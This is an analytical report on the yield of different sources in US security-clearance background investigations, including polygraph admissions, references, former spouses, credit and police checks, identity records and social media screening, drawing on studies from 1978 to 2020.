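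*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) is the paper most relevant to vetting. Some participants felt freer to talk because no person was listening, but some gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to keep a listener engaged. In one session the bot asked several questions at once, and the participant answered only the first part. A computer interviewer could ensure that every applicant hears every question, which would solve much of the "not asked" problem of 1978-79. But applicants already tend to be vague about how serious their problems are, and shallow answers would make that worse.

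### Admissions during polygraph examinations

The polygraph, by contrast, puts more pressure on the applicant. The Moynihan Commission, a review of government secrecy, explained that the test is not part of the standard investigation but that some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, add it. In a personnel investigation, much of the polygraph's value to an agency comes from what people admit during the examination.

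By that measure, the polygraph was five times as productive as the ordinary interview in the 1978-79 survey, with an index of 14.96. The 327 examinations contributed to 235 adverse findings, and no other source had revealed the problem in 220 of them. In the refused cases, the polygraph was the only source of 84 findings, 47 of which concerned drugs or alcohol. Most of these examinations came after the investigation, so examinations at the start might have produced different results.

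The 1996 results also depend heavily on the polygraph. Without the 46 re-examined CIA cases in which the polygraph supplied the material evidence, the number of denials and resignations falls from 45 to 25.

Carney also reports that the information the polygraph brought out matched other sources in severity in 88.2 percent of denied cases, compared with 6.7 percent for applicants' earlier accounts. But the polygraph sample must be very small. At most 20 of the 45 denials and resignations came from the polygraph group, and the only fraction of 20 or fewer cases that gives 88.2 percent is 15 out of 17.

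None of these figures shows that the polygraph can detect lies. Yield measures only how many people admitted something. It leaves out liars who passed and truthful people whom the examiner wrongly suspected, and researchers could count those only with an independent way of knowing the truth. Even worthless readings could produce plenty of admissions if applicants believed in them. Admissions are still useful because investigators can check them, while a suspicious reading with no admission gives investigators much less to work with.

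### Reporting after the clearance

The government also relies on disclosure after granting a clearance. Clearance holders have to report matters such as their own arrests and seriously overdue debts, and supervisors and colleagues have to report worrying conduct they see. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues measured how often such events reached the Defense Department's clearance system in *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019). They took events, mostly from 2014 to 2017, from five other defence databases and checked whether each had a matching incident report.

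Most events had none. The researchers put the unreported share at between 65 and 99 percent, depending on the type of event and on how strictly they defined a match. The highest figures come from strict definitions, such as counting only reports filed within one month. With the most generous definition for each type, the share of events with a matching report was:

- 9 percent of 64,918 positive drug tests;
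- 14 percent of 687 arrests;
- 19 percent of 9,523 alleged sexual assaults;
- 34 percent of 78,484 Army criminal investigations;
- 35 percent of 20,875 discharges for drugs.

The published percentages for two smaller groups are wrong. The researchers found reports for seven of 118 arrest warrants (6 percent) and 19 of 182 protection orders (10 percent), but their table gives 14.3 percent for both. The corrected figures show slightly more underreporting.

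These numbers are a poor guide to whether applicants lie, because an incident report required several people to act. The clearance holder or the commander could stay silent, or the security manager could fail to enter the event. The holder's silence made no difference for drug tests, because the laboratory sent each positive result straight to the person's command. Dickerhoof and colleagues call military commanders a critical point of failure for this reason. They could not tell whether commanders had dealt with some incidents locally, or whether the unreported events had harmed security.

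One possible cause is that the department did too little to hold people accountable for reporting security concerns, according to some experts interviewed for a companion study (PERSEREC, 2019). An applicant who leaves an arrest off her questionnaire risks her own clearance, and she knows an investigator will search the police records. If those experts are right, a supervisor who fails to report the same arrest a few years later has much less to fear.

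## What do references, neighbours, colleagues and former spouses add?

In a full investigation, an investigator seeks out people who know the applicant and questions them about her. *DCID 6/4 Annex B*, a set of quality guidelines from the Director of Central Intelligence, describes how these interviews should go. The investigator first establishes how long and how well the person has known the applicant, then asks about her honesty, finances, drinking, drug use, health, arrests, foreign travel and loyalty, and whether the person would recommend her for a position of trust. The investigator also asks supervisors and colleagues whether she follows company rules and protects confidential information. The interview ends with a question about who else knows her, which is one way to find developed references.

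### The 1996 results

Carney's study has the most complete figures on these interviews. The table shows how often each group gave information about an issue, counting only applicants who had one.

| People interviewed | Cases | Proved an issue | Corroborated an issue | Yield | Undisclosed yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed references | 928 | 2% | 13% | 15% | 3.2% |
| Developed references | 963 | 3% | 15% | 18% | 4.2% |
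| Neighbours | 983 | 2% | 8% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Employers and colleagues | 1,005 | 9% | 15% | 24% | 5.6% |
| Relatives | 204 | 8% | 45% | 53% | 3.9% |
| Former spouses | 163 | 21% | 41% | 62% | 12.3% |
| Doctors and other medical sources | 178 | 27% | 33% | 60% | 5.6% |

The last two columns are far apart because most people who mentioned a problem were repeating something the applicant had already disclosed. Employers and colleagues gave issue information in 233 cases, and the applicant had already disclosed it in 177 of them, or 76 percent. The share was almost the same for listed references, developed references, neighbours and former spouses, at 76 to 80 percent. The groups differed mainly in how often they reported a problem.

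Confirmation can still be useful, depending on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the engineer with the defaulted car loan is divorced. Her former husband co-signed the loan and has the lender's letters, so he can prove the default. A neighbour who once heard her complain about money can only corroborate it. Employers and colleagues proved an issue in 9 percent of cases, about three times the rate for developed references. References and neighbours mostly corroborated issues. Corroboration rarely settles whether a problem exists, but it gives an adjudicator a second opinion on how serious the problem is, which matters because applicants tend to play their problems down.

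Employers and colleagues also supplied the most undisclosed reports, 56, compared with 40 from developed references, 30 from listed references and 20 from former spouses. But former spouses yielded the most per case, with one undisclosed report for every 8 cases in which investigators interviewed one, compared with one for every 18 cases for employers and colleagues, 24 for developed references, 31 for listed references and 43 for neighbours. Carney did not record how many neighbours an investigator spoke to in each case, so each useful report could have taken considerably more interviews than these figures suggest.

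### Why former spouses and relatives score so high

Investigators interviewed at least one employer, neighbour and reference in the great majority of cases, but relatives in only 204 and former spouses in only 163. Carney does not explain how investigators chose those cases. Many applicants have no former spouse, which probably explains most of the missing interviews with former spouses. But nearly everyone has relatives, so investigators must have had some reason to approach them in some cases and not others.

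Investigators most likely interviewed relatives because they already knew about a problem and thought a relative could help clarify it. Foreign influence was the first issue listed in 151 of the study's cases, and an applicant's family would be the obvious people to ask about relatives abroad. The results fit this explanation. Relatives rarely gave information that proved an issue, and in about 92 percent of the cases where they gave issue information, the applicant had already disclosed it. Medical interviews show a similar pattern, with a high overall yield but a modest yield of undisclosed information. Carney notes that these interviews were not a standard requirement. An investigator would usually have no doctor to visit until someone had mentioned treatment.

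The 53 percent yield for relatives is therefore a poor estimate of what interviewing every applicant's family would yield. It may also be slightly too high, since another table in the study lists 100 productive interviews with relatives, which would be 49 percent. Relatives' undisclosed yield, 3.9 percent, is no better than that of developed references.

Former spouses told investigators about something undisclosed in 12.3 percent of cases, more than twice the 5.6 percent for employers and colleagues. Divorced applicants may well have more problems than others, especially with money, which would raise the yield of anyone who knew them. Even so, the result for former spouses is harder to explain away than the result for relatives. It rests on only 20 reports, but if the cases had been a random sample, which they were not, the range due to chance would be about 8 to 18 percent, still above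 the rate for employers and colleagues. The same calculation gives a range of about 2 to 8 percent for relatives, so their rate could easily be the same as anyone else's.

A former spouse has usually shared a home and often a bank account with the applicant, and may feel little need to protect her. Some will exaggerate or lie. *DCID 6/4 Annex B* tells investigators to find out whether anyone who reports damaging information has a grudge against the applicant. Former spouses gave enough information to prove an issue in 21 percent of cases, a higher share than any other group except medical sources, and spite can't account for all of those results.

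### Did developed references really do better?

Investigators seem likely to learn more from people the applicant did not choose, and the DCI Security Committee's survey of 1978-79 cases appears to confirm this strongly.

| Source, 1978-79 | Cases checked | Adverse findings | Findings per 100 checks | Productivity index | Findings from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed references | 3,126 | 293 | 9.4 | 1.96 | 79 |
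| Employment interviews | 4,724 | 277 | 5.9 | 1.23 | 66 |
| Listed references | 3,497 | 75 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Neighbours and housing records | 4,963 | 81 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 14 |
| People at schools and colleges | 2,506 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 4 |

In both studies, employers and colleagues produced more findings per check than listed references, who produced more than neighbours. Developed references produced 4.4 times as many findings per check as listed references in 1978-79. In 1996 they produced only about 1.1 times as many, a difference that chance could explain. If applicants simply named friends who would cover for them, the gap between developed and listed references should have been large in both studies.

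The committee's 1977 pilot makes the 1978-79 result look even more unusual. Of the pilot's 355 findings, adjudicators named listed references as the key source of 14 and developed references as the key source of only seven. The pilot's preference for sources that a basic investigation would include favoured listed references, but seven is still very few for a source that would look so productive two years later.

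One likely reason is that the later survey's instructions defined "developed sources" as those that did not fit any other heading, and there was no heading for former spouses, relatives or doctors. If Carney's team had counted all of those people as developed references, the category would have produced issue information in at most 478 of 963 cases, which is 3.2 times the rate for listed references. That maximum assumes that no two of these types of source produced issue information in the same case.

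The two kinds of reference also appeared in different kinds of cases. Investigations that looked back five years turned up unusually little, and they used listed references 1,292 times but developed references only 355 times. If neither kind of reference produced any findings in those cases, leaving them out would raise the rate to 3.4 findings per 100 checks for listed references and 10.6 for developed references, and the ratio would fall from 4.4 to 3.1. The catch-all category and the mix of cases could together account for nearly all of the gap between the studies, but only if both effects were close to the upper limits calculated here.

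Two other explanations are less convincing. The first is that investigators extended any case in which they found a problem, as the committee noted, and the extra people they found would often have counted as developed sources. Those people should mostly have confirmed known problems, but 27 percent of the findings from developed sources came from nobody else, compared with 4 percent for listed references. The second is the choice of measure, which made little difference in 1996. Developed references led listed ones by only 3 percent to 2 when the test was proof of an issue, and by 4.2 percent to 3.2 when it was undisclosed information.

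Listed references may also have become more useful by 1996, when applicant interviews were standard and investigators could ask them about specific problems the applicant had admitted. Neither study can test this. On the whole, the 1996 figures are the better guide to what an investigator gains by finding an acquaintance the applicant did not name, and the gain looks small.

### Why people hold back

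People who tell an investigator nothing may be withholding information or may have none to give. The yield figures can't distinguish between the two, but lack of knowledge must explain part of the result for neighbours. In *The Investigative Interview*, a review for PERSEREC, Bosshardt, DuBois and colleagues (1988) concluded that interviews with third parties were especially useful when the person knew the applicant well. Practitioners told them that employers were better sources than listed references. Hardly anyone had tested this at the time, but Carney's results later supported it.

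Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for friends and close colleagues. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, looked at why people with clearances so rarely report each other. They interviewed 45 security managers and other managers at 20 agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They mainly studied reports that people make on their own initiative, but found that supervisors and colleagues also revealed little when an investigator questioned them during a reinvestigation. Supervisors reported more than colleagues.

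The participants said they stayed silent because they didn't want to harm a colleague, feared repercussions for themselves, and found the rules vague. They also often could not see what a colleague's private troubles had to do with national security. Supervisors said they would certainly report a real threat but gave people the benefit of the doubt on personal matters.

Colleagues consider matters such as debt, drinking and emotional difficulties private, which seriously limits their usefulness as a source. Finances were the most common ground in the 2017 contractor denials, so colleagues may be least willing to discuss the subjects that most often lead to denials.

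Their promise to report real threats also deserves some doubt. Wood and Marshall-Mies describe Jerry Whitworth, a member of John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy. Whitworth's colleagues saw him copying from a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his locker and knew that he took classified material home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. A colleague did report Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, after seeing him carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building. Pollard's supervisor already distrusted him for lying and for requesting too many Top Secret documents. Two famous cases can't show how often colleagues speak up, but they suggest that witnesses who would report a spy may still fail to recognise one.

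People who fear being identified have some reason to. *DCID 6/4 Annex B* requires the investigator to explain that the applicant has the right to see what the interviewee said and to learn who said it, unless the interviewee asks for confidentiality. A nervous neighbour who does not think to ask for confidentiality may well say something bland. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that the Defense Department guarantee confidentiality to anyone who requested it when reporting a colleague, and that it publish a short list of behaviours that people must report, with examples.

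Private employers have the same difficulty when they ask for references. According to *What should I say?* (2023), a paper on reference checks, practitioners commonly recommend reminding the person giving the reference that the applicant has consented, that the law gives some protection to people who provide honest references, and that the answers are confidential. Security investigators could easily give all three reminders if they could actually keep the answers confidential. But an applicant would then struggle to rebut an accusation from someone she cannot identify.

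### In person, by telephone or by video

*DCID 6/4 Annex B* tells investigators to hold interviews face to face and in private. It strongly discourages telephone interviews and requires anyone who conducts one to explain why in their report. The reasoning is that people talk more openly to someone they trust, and trust is easier to build in person.

The research that Bosshardt and colleagues reviewed gives this rule only weak support. In job interviews and surveys, the telephone often worked as well as a meeting and cost less. They also found that verbal signs of deception, such as vague or implausible answers, are more reliable than gestures or facial expressions, and an investigator can hear those verbal signs over the telephone.

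People deciding whether to expose a friend have different motives from survey respondents or job applicants, and Bosshardt and colleagues warned that such differences made it risky to apply findings from other interviews to security investigations. A telephone interviewer might be just as good at confirming routine details but worse at persuading a reluctant colleague to talk.

ClearanceJobs describes telephone and other remote interviews as a growing part of federal vetting, after years in which investigators almost always met people in person. The policy has not been steady. In ClearanceJobs' *Are Phone Interviews Back for the Background Investigation Process* (2024), one commenter suggested that investigators could rarely telephone sources a few months earlier. Another, who had chosen a telephone interview as a reference to save a journey, found it so superficial that an emailed questionnaire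 might have done as well, but would have been comfortable with a video call. These are two opinions, and neither shows that the investigator learned less by telephone.

Neither of the two main studies compared yields by type of contact. The DCI Security Committee recommended that later researchers record the type of contact and the number of people interviewed. An agency could find out whether the type of contact matters by assigning references at random to a telephone call, a video call or a visit, and comparing the undisclosed yields. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 4 percent to 3 percent, each group would need roughly 5,300 cases with an issue. That is still feasible for a government that investigates so many people every year.

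### Interviews that investigators skipped or invented

A credit bureau keeps its own copy of a credit report, but often the only record of an interview is what the investigator wrote. This makes it easier for investigators to skip interviews or even make them up.

The data contain some signs of missing interviews. In 1978-79, the intelligence community's rules required developed references for anyone who needed access to sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted category of intelligence. The DCI Security Committee found that 104 of 2,213 such cases, or 4.7 percent, had no developed references recorded. At one agency the figure was 12.9 percent. Some of these gaps may be errors on the survey cards. In Carney's sample, 100 of the 1,028 cases had no interview with a listed reference. Some of the listed references may have moved away or refused to talk.

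Federal prosecutors have convicted individual investigators who deliberately reported interviews they never held. The best-known scandal involved USIS, a company that carried out investigations for the Office of Personnel Management. In 2014 the Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations as complete without the full quality review its contract required. The accusation was about skipped reviews, so it doesn't show how many interviews were missing or false. After the fraud investigations and a series of intelligence failures, the Obama administration announced in January 2016 that a new bureau would replace the office that had hired USIS.

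*DCID 6/4 Annex B* suggests three ways for agencies to check investigators' work. A supervisor can review the file, but a well-written fabrication will look complete. A senior colleague can accompany the investigator, who will presumably behave well while being watched. The agency can also contact a sample of the people named in the reports and ask what the investigator discussed with them, and only this check is likely to expose an invented interview.

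Fabrication probably lowers the measured yields, because an investigator who invents an interview has a strong incentive to make it favourable and avoid the extra work a damaging statement would create. The effect is small unless fraud is very common. If one in 20 of the neighbour interviews in Carney's sample had been invented, the yield of the genuine ones would have been about 10.5 percent instead of 10.

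Agencies could reduce the temptation by requiring fewer routine interviews and checking more of those that remain. PERSEREC's *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* offers some support for requiring fewer interviews, at least for people who already hold clearances. It found that investigators missed very little derogatory information when they interviewed references and neighbours only after another source had raised an issue.

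## What do credit, police and other records add?

Investigators can order most records without meeting anyone. In Carney's 1996 study, almost half of the reports of something the applicant had not disclosed came from records (182 of 369), and the other 187 came from interviews. The table shows what each type of record contributed. As with the interview figures, every applicant in the sample had at least one issue.

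| Record | Cases | Proved an issue | Corroborated an issue | Yield | Undisclosed yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial records | 987 | 15% | 14% | 29% | 7.2% |
| Local agency check | 1,001 | 15% | 15% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Employment records | 970 | 6% | 8% | 14% | 3.8% |
| FBI name check | 1,008 | 1% | 8% | 9% | 1.2% |
| FBI fingerprint check | 1,004 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Defense Department index of earlier investigations | 864 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
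| Security Investigations Index | 575 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Medical records | 219 | 28% | 36% | 64% | 7.3% |
| Residence records | 556 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Birth records | 909 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Education records | 666 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Financial records, presumably mostly credit reports, supplied 71 undisclosed reports, more than any other source in the study. Employers and colleagues came second with 56.

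As with medical interviews, investigators sought medical records in only a minority of cases, so the 64 percent yield is a poor guide to what a search of everyone's records would find. The two indexes of earlier investigations yielded almost nothing because most of these applicants had not been investigated before.

Employment records are an employer's personnel files, which may show why someone left or whether a manager disciplined them. They were less productive than interviews at the same workplaces and were seldom the only source of a finding. In the DCI Security Committee's survey of 1978-79 cases, the productivity index for single-source findings was 0.29 for employment records and 1.06 for employment interviews.

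Records and interviews evidently tend to expose different problems. In the same survey, police, credit, employment and school records revealed 579 adverse findings that no reference, neighbour, colleague or teacher had mentioned. Those people revealed 379 findings that were not in the records. Only about a fifth of the findings from the two groups came from both. Some findings also came from the applicant or from federal files, so an agency that dropped one group would not have lost all of that group's findings.

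### Credit reports

A credit bureau combines information from lenders across the country into one file per person. An investigator who requests the engineer's file will see her defaulted car loan even if she took it out in a state she left years ago and never mentioned the lender. The advantage of a national file over a local one is that the investigator does not need to know where to look.

Finances were the first issue listed in 290 of Carney's cases, and financial records gave issue information in 283 cases. The study does not match sources to issues, and some of the 283 cases must have involved a second or third issue. But the totals are close enough to suggest that credit reports showed most of the financial problems found.

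In about a quarter of the 283 cases, the applicant had not disclosed the information. For local agency checks the share was only 11 percent, although the two sources had almost the same overall yield. An arrest is harder to forget than a debt, and most applicants expect a police check. The engineer may not know that a hospital sold an old bill to a collection agency, or that her former husband stopped paying a card in both their names. The undisclosed yield includes such oversights as well as deliberate concealment, so the 7.2 percent figure does not measure how many applicants lied about money.

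Credit checks looked much weaker in 1978-79, with a productivity index of 0.65 against 2.03 for police checks. That means roughly three adverse findings per 100 credit checks and ten per 100 police checks. Financial problems were rarer in that survey, so the ranking of the two sources seems to depend on which problems are common among the applicants.

A credit report also shows debt much better than wealth. It may omit a loan from a relative, a debt to a bookmaker or an account in another country. An applicant with a secret second income might have an excellent report, since she pays her bills on time. The survey's coding form had headings for unexplained affluence and compulsive gambling, and the adjudicators appear to have recorded no findings under either in 5,204 investigations. The sample may have contained no such cases, or the sources may have been unable to detect them.

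### Local police files and the FBI's

When local police arrest someone and take fingerprints, they can send the prints to the FBI, which adds the arrest to a national file. The fingerprint check compares an applicant's prints with that file. It can find an arrest anywhere in the country, even if the applicant gave a false name, but only if the police sent the record. If they issued a citation, took no prints or never forwarded them, the record may exist only in a local office. The FBI name check is a separate search of the bureau's own files for the applicant's name.

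The local agency check is slower because an investigator has to approach each office separately, but it covers much more than serious crime. Criminal conduct was the first issue in only 69 of Carney's cases, while local checks produced issue information in 300. Alcohol was the first issue in 122 cases and drugs in 119, and both often bring people into contact with the police. Court files can also include lawsuits over unpaid debts.

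The DCI Security Committee compared the two kinds of police information directly. This table divides the 1,261 cases with adverse information by which check revealed it.

| | FBI fingerprints revealed something | FBI fingerprints revealed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Local police check revealed something | 49 (4%) | 272 (22%) |
| Local police check revealed nothing | 15 (1%) | 925 (73%) |

The local police had adverse information in 321 cases, and the fingerprint check produced any in only 49 of them, or 15 percent. Among the 254 cases that ended in refusal, police checks revealed something that fingerprints did not in 37, and the reverse never happened.

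One agency supplied 346 of the 5,204 investigations but 193 of the 488 findings from police checks. That is 56 findings per 100 cases, compared with about six at the other agencies, so the survey's overall police yield is a poor guide to what an ordinary employer would find. Police checks produced more findings than fingerprint checks both at that agency, by about four to one, and at the other agencies, by nearly six to one.

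Local police checks also miss things, and had revealed nothing in 15 of the 64 cases in which fingerprints revealed something. Investigators ask only in places they know about, so they could easily miss an arrest while the applicant was on holiday or in a town she left off her form. The fingerprint check is useful for catching what local checks miss, even though it added very little in total.

The local police check was productive in five times as many cases as the fingerprint check in the earlier survey and in about four times as many in Carney's 1996 sample. This small change could reflect a difference between the samples rather than a narrower gap between the two sources. Local agencies also supplied 33 undisclosed reports in 1996, compared with seven from fingerprints.

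Since then, the FBI has automated its fingerprint searches, and police departments can send prints electronically. This has probably closed much of the gap for arrests in which the police take prints, but it doesn't help with incidents in which they don't. National database entries also rarely describe what happened. The engineer's entry might read "disorderly conduct", while the officer's report describes a drunken fight with a neighbour. An adjudicator needs the details in the officer's report to decide how much the incident matters.

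Neither study can show how large the gap is today. An agency could find out by repeating the 1980 comparison on a few thousand recent cases in which investigators made both checks. The result would depend partly on whether local offices cooperate, because a police department that turns investigators away lowers the yield of local checks regardless of what records it holds. The DCI Security Committee warned that federal investigators were increasingly losing access to police records, which it considered among the most useful sources.

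The Defense Department's own files were the most productive federal files in the survey. They contributed 198 adverse findings and had an index of 1.03, compared with 0.40 for FBI fingerprints and 0.22 for the FBI's main files. Nearly half of the 198 came from one agency. The committee thought the search did well partly because it included military personnel files. If so, it was more like an employer rereading its own records than a search for crimes.

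### Checks that confirm who someone is

Birth, residence and education records revealed no undisclosed information in 2,131 checks, so they are the obvious sources to remove if yield is the only criterion. However, investigators request them mainly to confirm what the applicant has said, and none of the yield measures reflects that use.

The DCI Security Committee recognised that an investigation should detect false identities and establish a continuous identity, meaning that the person born under a name is the same one who went to school, held the jobs and now wants the clearance. Its survey covered neither task, although the coding form had a heading for false identity. Judging by the totals, no findings were recorded under that heading.

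Finding no problems in several hundred records does not rule out a rare one. If Carney's cases had been a random sample, finding no hidden problem in 666 education checks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 220, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 909 birth records, the limit is about one in 300. At that rate, 100 of every 30,000 people investigated would have a serious problem in their birth records. The actual rate may be far lower, but these samples are too small to establish that.

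Identity checks also matter more than other low-yield checks because the rest of the investigation depends on them. If the engineer has taken another woman's name and date of birth, the credit report will describe that woman's debts, and the police will search for that woman's arrests. Every check could find nothing disqualifying, and none of the results would be about the applicant. Fingerprints are an exception only if her prints are already on file.

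Deterrence is another reason to keep the checks, though neither study could measure it. An applicant who knows that an investigator will contact her university has good reason not to invent a degree. If this deters applicants from lying, the check finds nothing because it works, and its yield would rise only after agencies had cut back on checking enough for applicants to notice.

These arguments support confirming each important fact once. They give much less support for checking it repeatedly, since a degree or a birthplace doesn't change. They also don't justify using a slow method when a quick one is available. An official electronic record from a university is at least as good as a visit to the registrar.

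### Public posts and social media

Neither of the two main studies could cover social media, which agencies began to test as a source in the 2010s. According to *Social media could become part of security clearance process*, a news story reposted by Infowarrior, the subjects of several early pilots were volunteers who held clearances in good standing. The investigators also used Google and searched government and commercial databases for property and court records.

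In May 2016 the Director of National Intelligence signed a directive that permits agencies to collect public social media information but does not require them to, according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016). Evanina, who directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2016) that "public" includes anything available by subscription or purchase. He added that investigators may not ask applicants for passwords or make them log in to private accounts. They also may not create fake accounts to befriend someone under review, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Wants to Automate Social-Media Checks on Clearance Holders* (2016).

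The best-known result comes from the National Security Agency, which searched for the online activity of 175 of its employees. Defense One quotes the agency's security director as saying that about 45 percent of the searches (roughly 79) returned information relevant to the criteria for judging candidates, "some of which we didn't know before". The director did not say how many of those searches found something new, or how serious it was. Relevant information can still be trivial, such as a photograph of a foreign holiday that the employee had already reported.

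Other pilots produced lower figures. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes two with published results, in which about 10 to 20 percent of searches found something worth following up. Both recommended including the searches regularly in background checks, but neither found anything that would have justified refusing a clearance without further investigation. This is a weak objection to the searches, because much of what references and neighbours report wouldn't justify a refusal without further investigation either.

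A later series of pilots covered military applicants and both military and civilian clearance holders. Lang, Chandler and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC)*, report that public online information was in some cases the only source of a security concern. This is the most important claim about social media in these sources because it concerns information that the rest of the investigation did not provide, but Lang, Chandler and colleagues do not say how many cases there were.

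The results therefore give a rough yield for social media but no undisclosed or unique yield. Even the rough yield is hard to apply to new applicants because the pilots used volunteers. People with embarrassing posts are less likely to volunteer, and anyone who already holds a clearance has passed at least one investigation. Both factors would make the pilots understate what a search of new applicants would find. But applicants who know an investigator will read their posts can delete them or make them private.

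Social media searches were also expensive. At a 2016 hearing, Representative Stephen Lynch said they cost $100 to $500 per investigation, and the witnesses did not dispute it. Nextgov's *Federal background checks could soon factor in social media* (2016) multiplied this by about a million investigations a year, for a total of $100 million to $500 million. If 10 to 20 percent of searches produce something worth following up, each of those results costs $500 to $5,000. Assuming only a quarter of them are new, as with credit reports in 1996, each new result costs $2,000 to $20,000. This last estimate depends heavily on the assumed share.

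The Office of Personnel Management had planned to study these questions with 400 reports on public online information. It announced a contract and then withdrew the announcement, according to Nextgov's *OPM Announces -- Then Pulls Back -- Contract Award for Social Media Job Screening* (2015). A year later the agency's acting director described a pilot that would examine cost, quality, timeliness and, unlike the earlier pilots, whether the information was available elsewhere.

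Some members of Congress thought the value of checking social media was too obvious to need study. At a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2017), its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said that investigators look at social media first after every terrorist attack. Charles Phalen, who ran the bureau responsible for most federal background investigations, agreed that the information could be valuable and testified that his investigators already used it to resolve particular issues. He considered posts easy to collect but difficult to analyse at a price that agencies would pay.

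Phalen had the stronger argument, at least on the evidence available then. Before an attack, investigators don't know whose posts to read or what to look for, so they have to read the posts of a great many harmless people, and an angry remark that looks like a warning in hindsight may resemble thousands of others. Chaffetz was right, though, that several years of pilots should have produced clearer numbers. The Department of Homeland Security had the same problem when it tested social media searches on prospective immigrants and visitors. Route Fifty's *Social media screening pilots lack metrics, DHS IG says* (2017) reports that the department's inspector general found the pilots had no specific criteria for measuring effectiveness.

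The cost argument has weakened since 2020, when Lang and colleagues wrote that software could not interpret hyperbole, idioms and sarcasm, so a human analyst had to read everything. Current language models interpret all three far better, and an agency could now have software do the first reading for much less than $100 a person. People would still need to review whatever it flagged.

Making social media posts cheaper to review doesn't help when the posts aren't public. FAS's *Using Social Media in Background Investigations* points out that a search of public posts finds only people who advertise conduct that breaks the guidelines. Someone hiding a drug habit from her employer is unlikely to post about it under her own name.

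Agencies also had too little guidance on privacy concerns, so they held back from collecting social media data, according to *Reel Life vs Real Life*, a paper from INSA, an association of intelligence and security professionals. The paper adds that the 2016 directive gave agencies the authority to collect posts but no guidance on how to assess them.

### Wrong people and out-of-date records

The most basic error is attributing a record to the wrong person. Fingerprint checks largely avoid this, but name searches are more prone to it, particularly for common names, although a date of birth and a Social Security number help. Social media accounts are the hardest to match because people choose what to call themselves. According to MeriTalk, Evanina told Congress that the government had no real way to identify a "Bob Smith, who is really Tom Jones online". Garry Reid, a senior Defense Department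 intelligence official, gave a similar warning about handles, avatars and false information, according to MilitarySpot.

Mistaken identity can also hide a problem. If a search for the engineer returns the clean record of another woman with the same name, the investigator may never look for the engineer's own record. Lang and colleagues describe work on algorithms that match people to records more accurately, which should reduce both kinds of error in automated checks.

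Other records describe the right person but are out of date. A credit report may still list a debt the applicant has paid, and an arrest record may omit that the prosecutor dropped the charge or that a jury acquitted her. The DCI Security Committee noted that some of the adverse information in its survey consisted of allegations that investigators presumably resolved in the applicant's favour. This may be why only 56 percent of the drug trafficking findings appeared in cases that ended in refusal.

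Applicants still have to report arrests whose records have been sealed or expunged. If the local court no longer releases the file, the applicant may be the only source, and an investigator cannot easily check her account. If a copy survives in another database, the investigator may find an arrest that she left out because she believed she no longer had to mention it, and the omission will look like a lie until someone asks her about it.

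Errors of this kind distort undisclosed yield more than the other measures, since nobody can disclose a debt that belongs to someone else. If one percent of the credit reports in Carney's sample had contained a serious uncorrected mistake, those mistakes could account for about ten of the 71 undisclosed reports. The real number was probably lower, because the reviewers worked from completed files and investigators had usually interviewed the applicant by then. An agency that replaced interviews with automated searches would lose this check on errors unless it gave applicants another chance to see and dispute the results.

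## Do the same sources matter when a clearance is refused or revoked?

Agencies approve most people who have an issue, so a source can uncover many issues and still have little effect on who gets a clearance. The refused cases in the 1978-79 survey are the best test of this for applicants. A study of fiscal 1998 revocations covers people who already held clearances.

### The refusals of 1978-79

Agencies in the survey decided against 254 people, who had 409 adverse findings between them. The DCI Security Committee recalculated its productivity index for those findings alone. Several sources could reveal the same finding, so the first column adds up to more than 409.

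| Source | Findings in refused cases | As share of all the source's findings | From this source alone | Index, all cases | Index, refused cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed references | 110 | 38% | 14 | 1.96 | 2.92 |
| Employment interviews | 97 | 35% | 25 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Polygraph | 93 | 40% | 84 | 14.96 | 23.48 |
| Subject interview | 83 | 22% | 18 | 2.96 | 2.61 |
| Local police | 82 | 17% | 24 | 2.03 | 1.35 |
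| Defense Department files | 68 | 34% | 7 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Employment records | 42 | 23% | 6 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Credit | 31 | 26% | 6 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Neighbours and housing records | 23 | 28% | 3 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Listed references | 22 | 29% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| People at schools and colleges | 12 | 30% | 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| FBI fingerprints | 11 | 11% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The ranking of sources is broadly the same as for all adverse findings. The polygraph, the subject interview, developed references, employers and the police still rank high, and neighbours, listed references and schools still rank low. Across all cases, records revealed more on their own than interviewees did, but the order was reversed in the refused cases, where 119 findings came from interviewees but not records and 90 came from records but not interviewees.

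The police account for much of the change. Their files contain many traffic offences and misdemeanours, which agencies usually forgave. The agency that supplied two-fifths of the police findings was also fairly lenient, refusing clearance to only 20 of the 172 people it had adverse information about.

The mix of agencies distorts the other rows too. CIA polygraph cases and FBI special agent applicants made up 9 percent of the survey but 48 percent of the refusals (122 of 254), so any source those two agencies relied on will look as if it produces serious information. Some of the FBI's refusals had little to do with security. The survey's appendix lists applicants with asthma, diabetes or poor eyesight, and one who was too old.

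### Developed references and employers

Developed references contributed to more findings in refused cases than any other source, and their index of 2.92 was second only to the polygraph's. These results are weaker evidence than they appear for sending investigators to find people whom the applicant did not name, partly because the category also included former spouses, relatives and doctors.

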